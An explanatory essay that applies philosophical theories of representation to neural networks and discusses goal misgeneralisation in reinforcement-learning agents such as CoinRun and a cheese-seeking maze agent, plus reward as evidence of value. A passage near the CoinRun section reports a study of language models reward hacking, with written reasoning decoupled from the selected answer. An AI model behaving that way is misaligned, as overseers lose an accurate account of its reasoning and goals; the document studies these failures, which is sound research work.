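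Fred Dretske argued in the 1980s that learning gives a state its content. A state first happens to indicate some condition. If learning then gives that state control over behaviour because it indicates that condition, the state acquires the function of indicating it. This account fits the networks in which Chowers and Weiss froze random first-layer filters, since the filters already carried information and the later layers learned to use it. It fits less well when training shapes the filters and the layers that use them at the same time, because there is then no finished indicator for learning to put to use.

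A unit that indicates a step in brightness also indicates a boundary if the two coincide, so learning could have recruited it to indicate either. Dretske's answer was that an animal may learn several cues for one thing, and then the cues have only that thing in common. A unit that responded to changes in texture and colour as well as brightness would therefore be a better candidate for representing boundaries. By this standard, the third layer of Le and Kayal's VGG-16 is a better candidate than the first, because its best units detected boundaries between random colours far more accurately.

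Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that uses the representation. On her view, the content is whatever condition must hold for that part to do its job in the way that explains its past successes. The frog's digestive system needs food, so the state means something like "food here", and the frog is clearly mistaken when it responds to a pellet. The objection is that scientists who study frog vision explain the cells' responses by an object's size, contrast and movement, and whether the object is nutritious has no effect on the retina. It is also unclear which part of a network with many layers counts as the user. The last layer needs signs of cats, but the second layer may need only abrupt changes in brightness.

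Karen Neander's theory stays closer to that science. It holds that a detector represents the property it has the function of responding to, which in the frog's case is being small, dark and moving. The edge unit then represents a step in brightness, and its response to a shadow is correct. The drawback is that the frog's response to the pellet, a famous example of error, also counts as correct. The theory still allows for other errors, such as a damaged cell firing at nothing.

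In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. Feedback and other processes can stabilise certain results, such as correct answers about cats, and these become the system's tasks. The system performs these tasks by using relations between its internal states and the world, such as a correlation between a unit's activity and boundaries. On Shea's account, a state's content comes from the relation that best explains how the system performs its tasks. This suits trained networks well, but if two relations held without exception throughout training, both may explain the network's success equally well, unless its internal workings show that it relies on one of them.

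Some writers conclude that content is partly indeterminate. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* resists this conclusion, using the example of dragonfly neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. It warns that if we accepted indeterminacy in this case, we would have to accept it for many states in the human brain, against the practice of cognitive science. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also mentions the worry that behaviour and history may not determine exactly what a state represents, but still borrows from teleosemantics to explain how an AI system's state could amount to saying something about an object.

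### Edge detectors that measure curvature

Like the research on frogs, a study of an artificial network supports looking at what uses a unit's output. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to judge how strongly a surface curves, and in which direction, from the smooth shading across it. After training, its hidden units had receptive fields much like those of cells in visual cortex that researchers usually call edge or bar detectors, even though the network's task was to measure curvature.

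A small calculation shows how an edge filter can do this. Light comes from the right at 45 degrees onto a gently bulging surface, whose height falls away from the centre as ½kx², where *k* is the curvature and *x* is the distance from the centre. The surface tilts towards the light on the right and away from it on the left. With k = 0.2, the brightness values at three points in a row are about 0.55, 0.71 and 0.83, and the filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 0.28. With k = 0.1 it gives 0.14, and a surface that curves the other way gives a negative result. These patches contain no edges, but the filter's output is proportional to curvature as long as the light stays where it is.

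Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that it is hard to infer what a neuron does from its receptive field alone, and recommended also looking at its projective field, the connections it makes with later stages. This supports Millikan and Shea against anyone who calls the unit an edge detector because it responds well to edges. Neander could reply that the unit's function is to respond to a brightness gradient and that later units work out the curvature. Both descriptions are consistent with the network's training target, which was curvature.

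### Running right for a coin

In reinforcement learning, two descriptions of an agent's goal can fit its training equally well but predict different behaviour in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

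They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their formal definition requires that the agent appear to be pursuing a goal more than following a fixed routine, and that its reward be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't define how low the reward must be.

Writers describe what the agent learned in different ways, all consistent with its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as going to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested such descriptions by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, past the place where the coin used to be. This is evidence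 that the agent learned to move right, and it is evidence against both other descriptions.

The agent also estimates future reward, and training uses this estimate to improve its choice of actions. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So from the same coin rewards, the part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward.

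Small changes to the training levels, with the reward rule unchanged, were enough to separate the coin from the features that usually appeared with it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

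Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) generalize the point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the best way to pursue the wrong goal in a level is also a best way to pursue the right one, that level never gives a training signal against the wrong goal. Ordinary training also averages over levels, so rare exceptions have little effect. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always misses it in those levels still averages 0.99, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may leave the agent unchanged.

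Their remedy is a second program that searches for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. When the agent runs past the coin, the gap is 1, so the program gives it more such levels until its behavior changes. In experiments this made agents more robust, though not in every case. It also requires that someone can create levels where the coin is away from the wall and supply the right reward in them. Without such levels, running to the wall always earns the coin, and the program cannot detect the problem.

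*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that an algorithm from the company Aligned AI was given new levels without any reward and produced two hypotheses about the goal, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chose between them by picking one of two pictures. After retraining, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for one that moved right more or less blindly. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary. If it is correct, unlabelled levels and one human choice settled which goal was intended, a question the original rewards had left open.

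Language models can have the same problem. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies models trained with a correct reward on multiple-choice questions in which an answer's position correlates with its being right. It reports that this training can decouple the answer a model selects from the reasoning it writes, even though every training example is correct.

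### Shape, colour and earlier training

If several goals fit the reward equally well, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in a similar maze game with coloured crosses, rings and other figures. They trained 108 agents on one goal object or on two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Both experiments rewarded an object that had a shape and a colour, so the reward can't explain why one agent followed colour and the others followed shape.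 The images and networks differed, and either could be responsible.

The choices were also orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that the chance of choosing object A over object B is

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one object scores one point higher than another, an agent has a 73% chance of choosing it. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The researchers also found that a goal from the first stage of training kept some of its value after the second, and that a feature the agent already valued could prevent the agent from valuing a new one.

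They explain this with a model in which a few hidden values, such as the values of redness and of being a cross, grow by gradient steps. A simplified version shows how earlier training changes what an agent learns from the same reward. An object's score is 2a + b, where *a* is the value of its shape and *b* the value of its colour, and training raises the score from 0 to 5. The gradient for *a* is twice as large, so *a* grows twice as fast, and its value is also doubled in the score. Shape ends up contributing 4 points and colour 1. If the second stage keeps the shape and changes the colour, the new object starts with 4 points and needs only one more, of which 0.8 goes to the shape and 0.2 to the new colour. An agent that had started with this object would have given its colour a full point.

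### Changing activity inside the network

Testing an agent on new pictures shows how the whole agent generalises. To find out what a particular unit contributes, researchers can change its activity directly. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a maze agent from Langosco's group. The agent's reward was a piece of cheese, which in training was always in or near the top right corner.

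In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between cheese and corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close. This behaviour alone shows that the usual story, in which such an agent just goes to the corner, is too simple. Mini and colleagues also identified eleven channels, each a grid of units, in which activity followed the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activity values was often enough to send the agent to a chosen spot.

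As with the Sokoban agent, the change in behaviour is evidence that the agent uses the information. The 11% also shows that the channels carry something besides the position of the cheese. The swap cannot distinguish between some descriptions of what the channels represent. If cheese was the only yellow object in the mazes, the channels might follow anything yellow, and the only way to find out would be to test the agent in a maze with another yellow object, such as a banana.

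An experimenter could show the network the shadow, the lamp and the black cat to learn what activates the edge unit. She could then activate the unit artificially while the network processes a picture of a bare wall, and see whether later units respond as they would to part of an outline or whether the output only shifts towards "cat". She could also retrain the network on photographs full of shadows to see whether the unit changes when steps in brightness no longer indicate a cat.

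These experiments would establish the unit's causes and effects but not its content, because the theories differ on how to interpret the results. If the unit responds to the shadow and the later layers process its output as if it had detected an outline, Millikan can call the response an error and Neander can call it correct. Both would predict the same behavior from the network. The causal facts are enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier will label shadows as cats.

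### Reward as evidence

Reward itself might also be about something. At a symposium in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx proposed in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that reward signals in people and animals are evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value. On his account, the mind represents basic value and tries to obtain it.

His starting point is that reward has two jobs in reinforcement learning. It corrects the learner's estimates, and it is what the learner is supposed to maximise. A common rule for the corrections is

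δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next one, and *r* is the reward received between them. If a mouse hears a sound whose estimated value is 0 and then gets cheese, a reward of 1, δ is 1 and the estimated value of the sound rises.

Simple inborn signals for things like food and pain are good candidates for correcting a learner, but they poorly explain what people want. If people wanted only these signals, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them, and science and love would matter only as ways to get them. Another view identifies reward with reaching one's goals, such as proving a theorem, but people learn many of their goals, and that learning seems to require something to aim at already.

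De Font-Reaulx compares reward with sight to distinguish what updates an estimate from what the estimate is about. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree. In the same way, a reward signal would update an estimate of value, but the estimate would not be about the signal. Pressing a reward button would then produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knew where the signal came from could discount it.

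*Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, an essay on an online forum, makes a similar proposal, and Lorell explains the discounting in a comment. Wet pavement is evidence of rain, but it is weaker evidence once you know the sprinklers were on. His example is a person who tries ant larvae and feels disgust. Suppose she thought it 50% likely that the dish had little value for her and 20% likely that she had an inborn aversion to ants in the mouth, and that either would cause disgust. The disgust raises the probability that the dish has little value for her to 83% (0.5/0.6). If she then learns that she has the aversion, that probability falls back to 50%.

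The proposal assumes that minds represent value. Some researchers suspect that brains often learn which action to take without computing values, as a policy gradient seems to do. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that even policy-gradient methods involve value, though these methods don't consult an explicit representation of it when choosing an action.

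A harder question is why a mind's estimates count as estimates of basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says that nothing in the world need correspond to it. He also shows that ordinary learning arrives at the right values if the signals are correct on average, and fails if they mislead systematically, as when the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Yet a creature that seeks health and has a misleading signal would learn the same things from its rewards as a creature that seeks sugar. The two might differ after reading that a doughnut has 600 calories, if only the health-seeker then wanted it less. That difference would come from how each creature uses the information, since both have received the same rewards.

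The part of the CoinRun agent that estimates reward is in a similar position. Even if each coin was evidence about a hidden quantity, the evidence fitted "near the coin" and "at the wall" equally well in every training level. To favour the coin, the agent would have needed either other evidence, such as a level with the coin in the middle, or a built-in tendency to attend to coins more than walls.
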